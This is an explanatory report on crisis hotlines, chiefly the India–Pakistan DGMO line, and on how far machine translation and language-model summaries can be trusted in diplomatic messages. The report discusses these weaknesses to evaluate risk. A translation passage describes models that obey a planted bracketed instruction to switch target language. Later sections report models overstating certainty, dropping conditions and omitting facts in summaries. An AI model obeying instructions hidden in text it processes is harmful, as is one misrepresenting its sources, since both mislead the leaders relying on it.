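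Chinese officials only had to answer a call in 2001 and 2023, but an AI hotline would require them to make one, within minutes, to admit that one of their own systems had gone wrong. Officers who need the leadership's approval before they speak could not do that. The numbered emergency messages that Washington and Moscow agreed on in the 1970s suggest a solution. If Xi and the American president approved a short list of such messages in advance, a duty officer could send the one meaning "unexplained AI activity, under investigation" without drafting anything or asking permission.

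The receiver would then have to decide how much to trust the message. "Under investigation" commits the sender to very little and is probably true in the first few minutes of almost any accident. "Unauthorized" is a much stronger claim, but a government that had ordered the attack would say it too. The receiver can rarely check who gave a machine its orders, but it can see whether the intrusion stops. A sender that wants to be believed should therefore shut the system down at once and say when it did so, so the receiver can check the time against its own network logs.

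## What does the India–Pakistan military hotline show?

Since the aftermath of their 1971 war, India and Pakistan have had a military hotline that is normally answered, which Washington and Beijing still lack. It connects the two armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), who plan operations and brief their army chiefs. Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025) describes it as modeled on the Moscow–Washington link, but unlike that link, it is a telephone line. The two armies use it every week.

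The Indian end of the hotline is a phone on a table in South Block, a government building in New Delhi. Officials told Singh (2025) that a major or a lieutenant colonel is always on duty beside it and that nobody else uses it. When the officer picks up the receiver, a phone rings 700 kilometers away at Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi. The weekly call is on Tuesdays at 10 a.m., according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*. The conversation is mostly about the Line of Control, the de facto border through Kashmir.

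The generals don't need an interpreter because officers in both armies work in English, and spoken Hindi and Urdu are close enough for conversation. Some also have family roots in the other country. When the DGMOs met at the border in December 2013, India's Vinod Bhatia turned out to have roots in Multan, now in Pakistan, and Pakistan's Aamer Riaz in Kapurthala, in India. Riaz sent Bhatia a Multan sweet a few days later.

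The officers who use the hotline can settle matters within their armies' control, such as when a ceasefire starts or how a stray soldier gets home, but their governments decide whether to fight. Even their 2013 meeting took place only because the two prime ministers had agreed to it.

A working hotline also doesn't help if a commander chooses not to use it. In Arms Control Wonk's *DGMO* (2011), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon recalls visiting Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's DGMO from 1993 to 1995, while the Indian and Pakistani armies were shelling each other. Musharraf had a long list of complaints but had not called his Indian counterpart. "It would give him more satisfaction than it would give me," he said.

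The two countries have several other links, which Sethi (2024) reviews in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*. Local commanders have their own lines, which they used in 2005 to coordinate earthquake relief across the Line of Control. The prime ministers have had a hotline since 1989. In 2004 the governments agreed on a line between their foreign secretaries, the senior officials of the two foreign ministries, to reduce nuclear risks, but Miller cites a description of it as moribund.

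India and Pakistan have two written agreements that work without anyone making a call in a crisis. Under a pact not to attack each other's nuclear sites, they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. According to Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, a 2005 agreement requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests and keeps the tests away from the border.

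### Three crises, 1986 to 2002

In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Pakistan kept its armored reserves in the field after its own exercises, and by January each side suspected the other of preparing to attack. The two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) were in contact, but India's description of the exercise did not reassure Pakistan. Diplomats ended the crisis in February with an agreement to withdraw troops sector by sector, which let each side watch the other pull back. The armies adopted weekly calls only in 1990, after another scare.

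Pakistan lied to India over the hotline in 1999. That spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied Indian mountain posts, while Pakistan maintained that they were Kashmiri militants. India's army chief, V. P. Malik, deliberately kept the Tuesday calls going. He wrote later that the Pakistanis began with "feigned ignorance" and talked of "defusing the situation" once India had started using air power. The denials did not persuade him, but he learned something about the pressure on Pakistan from the change in tone between calls.

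The war ended mainly because of American mediation. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton in Washington on 4 July. The DGMOs then met on the Indian side of the border to arrange the details. India's general showed captured maps and identity papers that proved the intruders were soldiers. According to Malik, General Tauqir Zia of Pakistan did not dispute the evidence but cursed the "fool" who had marked the map.

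In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India began the largest mobilization in its history. The DGMOs still held their weekly call on 8 January 2002. Official sources told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that neither general saw "any gathering of war clouds." They may have been right about that week, but in May gunmen killed soldiers and their families at an Indian army camp in Jammu, and war looked likely again. President George W. Bush appealed personally to both governments. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, promised to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir, a commitment no DGMO could have made, and Bush's envoy Richard Armitage took that promise to India.

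### The false foreign minister

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Pakistan began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed 166 people. Late on the 28th, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The staff should have taken his number and message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the high commission and called back. According to Dawn, which broke the story, senior aides skipped these steps and put him through. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the attackers.

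Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert for about a day, and fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition. Security officials briefed reporters on the threat and talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, was in Delhi at the time and had spoken cordially with the real Mukherjee that day. Islamabad sent a plane to bring him home.

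The hoax was uncovered when US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, whom the Pakistanis had alerted, called Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he denied having spoken to Zardari. The impostor had tried to reach Rice too, but her department's checks stopped him.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted the call had come from "a verified official phone number" at India's foreign ministry. India suggested that someone had manipulated the caller ID. A year later, Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a mobile phone in a Karachi prison cell, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. If Dawn was right, the staff had at best verified a number that the caller was not using.

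An Indian foreign ministry official made the denial harder to believe. American diplomatic cables obtained by The Hindu show that she told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador guessed that she had seen talking points for a call that never took place.

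This was a clear case of manipulated threat perception, and the message should have failed at the second step, authentication. Calling back on a known number would probably have exposed the caller within minutes, and it would also help against a cloned voice today. The DGMO line offered another check, because a man with a mobile phone could not have got onto it. Pakistan's DGMO could have used it to ask whether his counterpart knew of any ultimatum. A denial would have given Zardari's staff a reason to check who had called, though it would not have proved that India was peaceful.

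### A missile and no call

The prime ministers did not use their hotline in February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir and India responded with its first air strikes on Pakistani soil since 1971. Sethi reports that Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, instead sent word through diplomats that he wanted to talk to Narendra Modi. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, wrote in his memoirs that each side thought the other was preparing nuclear weapons, and that his team spent the night convincing both that they were wrong. If his account is accurate, outsiders corrected the most dangerous false beliefs of the crisis.

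On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The unarmed missile damaged some houses near Mian Channu but hurt nobody. *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (Bloomberg News, 2022), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. It also reported that India did not use the hotline between the army commanders, and that its air force concentrated on shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches.

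Pakistan announced the incident on the 10th after hearing no explanation, and India acknowledged the accident on the 11th. Some Indian sources reportedly claimed that India had told Pakistan earlier. A Pakistani think tank, the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, replied in *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation* that India's official statements mentioned no such contact, and asked when any contact took place and which offices were involved.

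India could hardly have called before the impact. Christopher Clary of the Stimson Center told Bloomberg that even if Pakistani radar had detected the missile, there would have been only minutes or seconds to coordinate a response. A call would have been useful afterward, while Pakistan was deciding whether to retaliate. India could have said that the missile was Indian, that the launch was an accident, and that the missile carried no warhead, which Pakistan could have checked from the wreckage. India could also have said that it had shut the launchers down.

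India had used the line for a similar purpose in October 2011, when one of its army helicopters strayed into Pakistan in bad weather, and Pakistan returned the helicopter and crew the same day. It did not do so in 2022, possibly because the air force had fired the missile and the DGMO, an army officer, heard late or had no permission to speak. The 2005 agreement did not apply, because it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles and not cruise missiles. India may also have been embarrassed. Its first statement blamed a "technical malfunction," but in August an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022).

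### The call of 10 May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and launched Operation Sindoor on the night of 6–7 May, striking what it called terrorist bases there. The next four days included the first large-scale air combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states, as Bunn (2026) notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*.

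The day after the fighting ended, India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, described how it stopped (The Week, *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding*, 2025). He said he and his staff were about to review the previous night's events when his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, sent a hotline message asking to talk. They spoke at 3:35 p.m. Indian time and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m.

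The governments disagree about what led to the call. The Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor* gives Ghai's version of the first night. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan never requested ceasefire* (2025) gives the version of Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry. Arab News's *Pakistan military says did not request ceasefire amid military confrontation with India* also reports his denial that Pakistan had broken the truce.

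| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did India want when it made contact after its first strikes? | To explain why it had attacked; Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the request | A ceasefire; Pakistan said it would answer after it had retaliated |
| Who asked to stop on 10 May? | Pakistan, after Indian strikes on its air bases | Nobody in Pakistan; it was responding to India's earlier request |
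| What did other countries do? | The two militaries worked it out directly | International go-betweens asked Pakistan to respond |
| Who broke the truce that night? | Pakistan, with gunfire and then drones | Not Pakistan |

In the first row, the two sides seem to describe the same contact. Either Pakistan's military took Ghai's explanation as a plea to stop, or one side has since changed its account to look stronger. Nobody has published a recording or transcript that would show which happened.

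President Trump announced the ceasefire before India did and said that the United States had mediated it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that the two countries would start talks "on a broad set of issues at a neutral site," but India's information ministry said there was no decision to hold any, according to Dawn. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, later denied that any leader had asked India to stop or that trade had been a factor, the Hindustan Times reported.

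The denials are compatible with a large American role. India's official account, published by the Consulate General of India, San Francisco, says that Vice President JD Vance telephoned Modi on 9 May to warn of a major Pakistani attack. Jaishankar told parliament that July that other countries had called on 10 May to say Pakistan was ready to stop, and that India had insisted on hearing it from Pakistan through the DGMOs. So outsiders probably told India that Pakistan was willing to stop, and the generals then turned this into an order to stop at a set time. India had a political reason to want the request to come through the military hotline, since it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir.

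Indian generals still give different reasons for the call. Ghai said in Punjab Kesari's *‘Pakistan requested to stop’* (2026) that Pakistan had been "compelled to negotiate." Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff in 2025, said in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) that he thought Pakistan asked because it believed its strikes had achieved their aim, while India had more waves of strikes planned. If Chauhan is right, a false belief helped to end the fighting, and India had no reason to correct it over the hotline. But his version flatters India, and The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* criticizes the gaps in a lecture he gave later that month.

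On 11 May Ghai sent another hotline message, accusing Pakistan of violations and threatening to respond to any more "fiercely and punitively." According to Open Magazine, the violations then stopped. The DGMOs talked at about 5 p.m. on 12 May, five hours later than planned. IANS's *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration* cites Indian officials as saying that Pakistan indicated in the call that it would not take the conflict further. The DGMOs also agreed to consider reducing troops near the border, and were in contact again within days.

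Neither government has said much about the line since then. Yousaf (2026) reported in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* that serving foreign ministry officials from both countries joined retired officers and politicians in Colombo in June 2026 for unofficial talks, which Sri Lankan media said were mainly about crisis communication. In October, Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians at the border, and India replied that those involved had crossed illegally. Each government summoned the other's top diplomat, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026).

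### What two generals can settle

The DGMOs agree most easily on facts both armies want settled, such as where a helicopter came down or when firing will stop. They rarely agree on who fired first. India counted 881 ceasefire violations in Kashmir in 2017, while Pakistan's DGMO recorded 1,299, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir* (2018). In one call, Pakistan's general raised the deaths of four of his soldiers, and India's general answered that Pakistan had started every violation (ARY News, *Pakistan, India DGMOs make hotline contact after ceasefire violations along LoC*).

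Routine calls are useful even when the two officers argue, because each army learns how the other normally sounds. Johnson had no such baseline when he received Kosygin's first message in June 1967. The officers also share a language, so they need no translator, and because both run operations, they can discuss a gun position or an air corridor in detail that their prime ministers would not know.

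A director general of military operations (DGMO) is an unreliable source on whether his country means to attack. He would help plan the operation and be under orders to hide it, and if his government had not yet decided, he could not speak for it. In India, civilian leaders make that decision. Pakistan's army has much more say over war, so a call to its DGMO may reach someone closer to the decision than a call to the prime minister would. During the Kargil fighting, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, telephoned his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, more than once. Sharif later said that his generals had not told him the full plan. Pakistan's DGMO, Tauqir Zia, did know the plan, and he spoke to India's DGMO by phone every Tuesday.

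## How far can machines be trusted to translate diplomatic and military messages?

Most rival leaders need a translator to talk to each other, though India's and Pakistan's generals do not. AI systems now do some of the American government's translation, mostly of unclassified material.

### What governments already use

The US State Department deployed a chatbot called StateChat in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk. Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* reports that staff use it for translation, among other things. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes StateChat as a tool for sensitive but unclassified work, and adds that an earlier pilot digitized, translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents.

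The State Department has changed the model behind StateChat for reasons unrelated to translation. It replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president told agencies to cancel their contracts with Anthropic, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than Claude's.

The Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and announced on 31 August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. More than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months, according to the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026). The Department of War has certified the platform's tools for controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon also has a contract with LILT, whose software translates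 text, video and audio to and from English, DefenseScoop reported. CDO Magazine's *DoD CDAO’s AI Language Initiative Speeds Mission Support at WHINSEC* (2026) says the Army, Navy and Air Force are all getting LILT's software.

Public accounts of these tools describe security in more detail than human review. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that the $18.2 million in funding for StateChat also paid for governance and training, but a published rule on when a linguist must check a translation is harder to find.

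None of these accounts describes AI being used on a leaders' hotline. That is weak evidence that no government uses it there, because governments publish little about how they staff those lines. In a 2012 description of the Pentagon's terminal for the Moscow hotline, human translators do the work.

### Why the mistakes are hard to see

A language model writes a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source text *x* and the translation so far. The software adds a likely token and repeats the process. The probability of a whole translation *y* is therefore a product:

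P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A translation model chooses each new word to fit the words before it, which makes the result fluent even when an earlier word is wrong. Suppose Southland writes, in its own language, "Our ships will not enter the strait." If the model has written "Our ships will" and gives "enter" a higher probability than "not," it will finish the sentence as "Our ships will enter the strait." Northland's president would then read a fluent English sentence that reverses Southland's promise.

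The statistical systems that were common until about 2016 made errors that were easier to notice. They combined short phrases from earlier translations, and when they had too few translations to draw on, they scrambled the word order or left words untranslated. A reader who knew no Russian could often tell that something had gone wrong.

Software that checks translations can also overrate fluent text. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to pick the best version of each. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language. Most were well-written Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

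Language models may also obey instructions in the text they are translating, a weakness that dedicated translation software largely lacks. In one example from *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the task is to translate an English sentence into French, but the text begins with a bracketed note saying that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models switched to Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note into French along with everything else.

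### How good the translations are

The main public test of machine translation is a contest held each year at the WMT conference. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues chose difficult texts and asked annotators to mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100 (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For Korean, the score was instead a count of penalty points, so zero was the best possible result.

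The last column of the table gives the approximate average score of six leading systems in the 2026 round, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. It is calculated from figures by Kanojia and colleagues, who entered that round and analyzed the released ratings, not from an official summary.

| English into | Best machine, 2025 | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Human translators, 2025 | Leading systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
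| Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 70.5 | 82 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 88.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 77 |
| Korean | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.9 | 81 |
| Hindi, Persian | Automatic scores only | Automatic scores only | No human scoring | Not in the contest |
| Urdu | Not in the contest | Not in the contest | Not in the contest | Not in the contest |

The texts and scoring sessions differed between the two years, so the drop for Chinese does not mean that the systems got worse. The 2026 figures are also based on only 25 documents for Chinese and 51 for Korean.

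In the 2025 contest, the best machines beat the human translators in Russian and Chinese and tied with them in Korean. GPT-4.1, the model that StateChat adopted, also beat the humans in Russian and Chinese. This doesn't show that a machine would beat the linguists at the Pentagon, because, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, the contest's human translations do not get the level of editing that translators give to high-stakes texts. The annotators also disagreed a good deal, with a correlation between their scores of only 0.36 for Russian and 0.23 for Chinese, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Across all the systems they scored for Russian, they found an average of 0.9 major errors per passage of roughly a hundred words, about the length of Kosygin's messages in 1967.

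The test texts included opinion columns, social media threads, YouTube transcripts and an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, but nothing like diplomatic correspondence. The best system scored 94.8 in Russian on the story but only 77.0 on the transcripts, which contained speech-recognition errors. A telephone hotline with automatic translation would also produce such errors.

The contest also leaves out translation into English, the direction that matters most to an American president. None of the 2025 language pairs had English as the target, and neither do any that WMT (2026) lists for 2026. The scores therefore bear on how well a machine in Moscow or Beijing would translate an American message, and only indirectly on how well one in Washington would translate the reply.

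WMT24++, an older test, covers translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes it as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 contest. A government that buys translation software because of a high score should check which test the score came from.

### Tone, politeness and deliberate ambiguity

An overall translation score does not show how often a system drops a "not" or turns "may" into "will." Those errors matter more in a warning than in fiction. Modal verbs are especially risky to translate because languages divide their meanings differently. The Russian *mozhem*, for example, can mean "we can" or "we may," so it could be a boast about ability or a hint about intentions.

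The *Last Translation Benchmark* also has no separate category for negation, conditionals or modal verbs, but it covers tone and ambiguity, and 73% of its examples are translations into English. Volunteers submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages. A text qualified only if most of the machine translations shown to the volunteer failed and a human translation passed. The volunteer also wrote rules for what a correct translation must get right. Language coverage is uneven. Chinese appears in 288 examples, Hindi in 178, Persian in 98, Korean in 57, Russian in 51 and Urdu in 8.

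Zouhar and colleagues selected a set of 911 texts for scoring. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 37–44% of them, depending on which AI system checked the rules. Human translations passed on at least 90%, but they had an advantage because the same person wrote the translation and the rules. The texts are deliberately hard, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary messages, and models released since September may do better.

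More worryingly, the failed translations looked good. Other AI systems that rated Gemini's translations without seeing the rules gave them average scores of 72 to 87 out of 100. Bilingual annotators at first gave the human translations 81 and Gemini's 77, but after reading the rules they changed the scores to 91 and 68. A reviewer who knows both languages may therefore approve a fluent mistake unless someone points out the word that matters.

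One of the examples is an ancient oracle's reply to a soldier: *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*. He will return and not die in the war if *nunquam* ("never") belongs with the words after it, but he will never return if it belongs with the word before it. The oracle meant to leave both readings open. Most models added commas in their German translations that left only the reading in which the soldier lives.

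Diplomats also use vague wording on purpose. Brezhnev's letter of October 1973 threatened only to consider "appropriate steps," and a translation that said "military steps" would have removed the flexibility he had kept. Even if the translator had guessed his meaning correctly, the translation would have been bad because Washington would not have known that he had avoided the word "military."

Machines also mistranslate politeness. In a Korean example, a shopkeeper politely calls an elderly stranger "grandmother," and most models translated the word as if she were his relative. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten systems on 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, with a checklist for each scene. All ten did best on literal meaning, worse on intent and tone, and worst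 on politeness and social fit. An AI system wrote the checklists and did most of the grading, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the order of these categories, which was the same for every system.

Such errors could do harm in a crisis. In 1973 Kissinger found Brezhnev's salutation peremptory and treated it as a sign of hostility. A machine that translated a polite form of address too bluntly could give another adviser the same impression.

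The systems translate better when they have more context. On the harder scenes, they met 36% of the checklist with only the text, 40% with a description of the situation as well, and 51% with detailed instructions and notes on both cultures. Zouhar and colleagues found a larger effect when they showed the models the volunteers' rules, which raised the average pass rate from 7% to 90%, though some of the rules gave away the answer. When the models had to write their own rules first, they passed only 13%, so they rarely found the traps that they could often avoid once somebody else had pointed them out.

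### One warning, two translations

Suppose that Moscow sends this sentence during a NATO exercise:

*Если учения не прекратятся, мы будем вынуждены принять ответные меры.*

Word for word, it says "If exercises not cease, we will-be compelled to-take answering measures." Both of these translations are defensible:

- "If the exercise does not end, we will have to take steps in response."
- "If the exercises do not stop, we will be forced to take retaliatory measures."

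A president who reads the first version might expect a protest or a rival exercise. The second sounds more like a threat of force and seems to demand an end to more than one exercise. The difference comes from three choices.

| Russian | Milder | Harsher | What would help a translator choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ucheniya*, a plural that Russians also use for a single exercise | "the exercise" | "the exercises" | How many exercises are under way, and which ones Moscow has complained about |
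| *budem vynuzhdeny*, "will be compelled" | "will have to" | "will be forced to" | Whether the sender uses this as a stock phrase |
| *otvetnye mery*, "answering measures" | "steps in response" | "retaliatory measures" | What Moscow did the last few times it used the phrase |

Russian officials use *otvetnye mery* for anything from expelling diplomats to deploying missiles, so a dictionary isn't enough to translate it. The translator would want to see Moscow's earlier messages in the same crisis. If last week's message expressed only "concern," this one is stronger, and the English should make that clear to the president. It would also help to know whether the foreign ministry or the general staff drafted the message, and how Moscow has translated the phrase in its own English statements.

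The wording rules out some translations. "We may respond" is too weak because *budem* is a plain future tense, and "we will attack" is too strong because the sentence doesn't specify the measures.

A language model can produce either translation in a second or two. If the user supplies the earlier messages, the model may well choose sensibly between the two versions. Without those messages, a model whose training data ended in May 2024 has no record of how Moscow has used the phrase since. The larger problem is that the president would normally see only one version, with no sign that another was possible. The translator, human or machine, should give the preferred version and add a short note: "'Measures' is unspecified; this phrase can include nonmilitary steps."

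### What machines do well

The strongest argument for using machines anyway is their speed. On the last morning of the Six-Day War, a translator took about eight minutes to make a sight translation of Kosygin's threat. A machine would have produced a complete draft in under a minute. Thompson could have compared the two and spent his time on the phrases where they differed.

Cost is hardly an obstacle to machine translation. Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 cents to translate a thousand short texts. Machines can also translate at night, when a government that staffs a Russian desk around the clock may have nobody on duty who reads Urdu or Korean.

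Results vary widely for less common languages. In the 2025 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and the human translators scored 92.6. In Icelandic, the humans led 87.5 to 77.6. One system in the *Last Translation Benchmark* translated "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language spoken in Tanzania, into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" So a machine can be least reliable in the languages where a government has the fewest people to check it. It is still useful there for deciding which messages a linguist needs to read immediately.

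A machine can also check a human translation, since even good translators make mistakes under pressure. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In the 2026 contest, an AI judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked human translations written from scratch in the middle of the field, with an average rank of 13.3, and machine drafts corrected by people at the top. But human raters ranked the translations written from scratch first, according to Kanojia and colleagues. The judge may have penalized translators for departing from the structure of the original, which good translators often do. AI judges also tend to give their own output higher scores, so the model that checks a translation should not be the one that wrote it.

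False alarms limit the value of using a machine to check human translations. Suppose, hypothetically, that human translators make a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 messages, and that a machine flags 60% of those mistakes but also 10% of the sound translations. It will flag about 11 messages in 100 (1.2 + 9.8), and only about one flag in nine will mark a real mistake. The flags are still useful if a linguist can check each one against the original in a minute. If the software replaced the human's wording whenever it disagreed, it would change about eight sound translations for every mistake it caught.

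## What do language-model summaries change or leave out?

A language model can shorten a message as well as translate it, and a busy president may hear only the short version. Faithfulness is the degree to which a translation or summary conveys its source without changing, adding or omitting anything that matters. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a checker can judge a summary against its source without knowing whether the source is true. A faithful summary of a lie therefore repeats the lie, so a leader who understands the message still has to decide whether to believe it.

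Suppose Southland writes: "Our ships leave at dawn for an exercise. They will stay south of the strait unless a storm forces them north." A summary can go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | Faulty summary | Effect on Northland |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | "Ships leave at dawn for a live-missile exercise, south of the strait unless there is a storm." | Worries about missiles that Southland never mentioned |
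| Altered content | "Ships leave at dusk for an exercise, south of the strait unless there is a storm." | Thinks the ships have sailed half a day early |
| Omission | "Ships leave at dawn for an exercise." | Loses the one promise it could check by radar |
| Lost hedging or conditions | "Ships leave at dawn for an exercise and will stay south of the strait." | Takes a ship sheltering from a storm for a broken promise |

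A lost condition is a kind of omission, but it does extra harm because the sentence that remains promises more than Southland did.

### How researchers measure each failure

Software can find much of what a summary adds or alters by estimating the probability that the source supports each sentence. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used this method to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, produced by three models that each summarized 200 trials for three audiences. A summary's score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 50%. This score doesn't measure omissions, so a summary with only one sentence would score perfectly if that sentence was rated as supported.

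Researchers check for lost hedging by comparing how certain a summary and its source sound. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives an AI judge, a language model that grades text, a list of questions such as whether the summary drops words like "may" or presents a conditional claim as definite. People often disagree about how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge in that study matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did.

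To find an omission, a checker must judge whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it is there. *OmitEHR* (2026) separates these two judgments for hospital records. The first is hard to standardize. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two advanced models barely agreed on which medical details were important, with an agreement score of 0.18. Agreement reached 0.66 with written criteria, although the researchers also changed the models and some of the details. A government that wanted to check summaries of crisis messages would likewise have to write down what they must include, such as deadlines, conditions, offers and requests for a reply.

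### Why omissions are hard to catch

Omissions are harder to check than false statements because the summary contains no sentence to compare with the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) detects them by altering one fact in the source *X* to make *X*′ and measuring how much the probability of the summary *S* falls. The difference is Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′), where ℓ(*S* | *X*) is the average log probability per token that a language model gives *S* when it has *X*. If "south of the strait" becomes "north of the strait" in Southland's message, a summary that mentions the south becomes much less probable, so Δ is large. If the summary omits the promise, its probability hardly changes, so Δ is close to zero.

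The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. When they compared a randomly chosen summary that included the fact with one that omitted it, the method gave the second a higher omission score 76–83% of the time, using scores averaged over several altered sources. The best method that examined only the text did so 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. But much of the signal came from wording. When the researchers corrected a simpler version of the method for the effect of harmless rephrasing, its success rate fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so they must already suspect that it might be missing.

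Fox and colleagues found that ordinary AI judges often miss omissions without that help. They studied the notes that AI "scribes" write from conversations between doctors and patients, where leaving out an allergy can be dangerous. They tested eight designs of AI judge on 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, which was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission.

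Rewording the judges' instructions and taking votes did not fix this. Listing the facts in the conversation first and then checking the note for each one helped. The version that caught the most omissions found them in only 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound ones. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. That is a good reason to have a person compare a summary with the original, even after a machine has approved it.

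### How often models overstate

The best-known study of overstatement is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). It examined 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles, looking for conclusions broader than those in the original. A summary counted as broader if it dropped the limits on whom a finding applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned the finding into a recommendation. In one case, coffee that "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them. In a hotline message, the same change of tense would turn "our ships did not enter the strait," a statement about last night, into "our ships do not enter the strait," which could be read as a standing policy.

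ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with 4–19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures include some harmless changes, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

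Belem and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower question, whether the rewritten text sounds as certain as the original. Their results for three of the larger models follow.

| Model | Science finding rewritten as news: certainty changed | Certainty raised | Radiology sentence paraphrased: certainty changed | Certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
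| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

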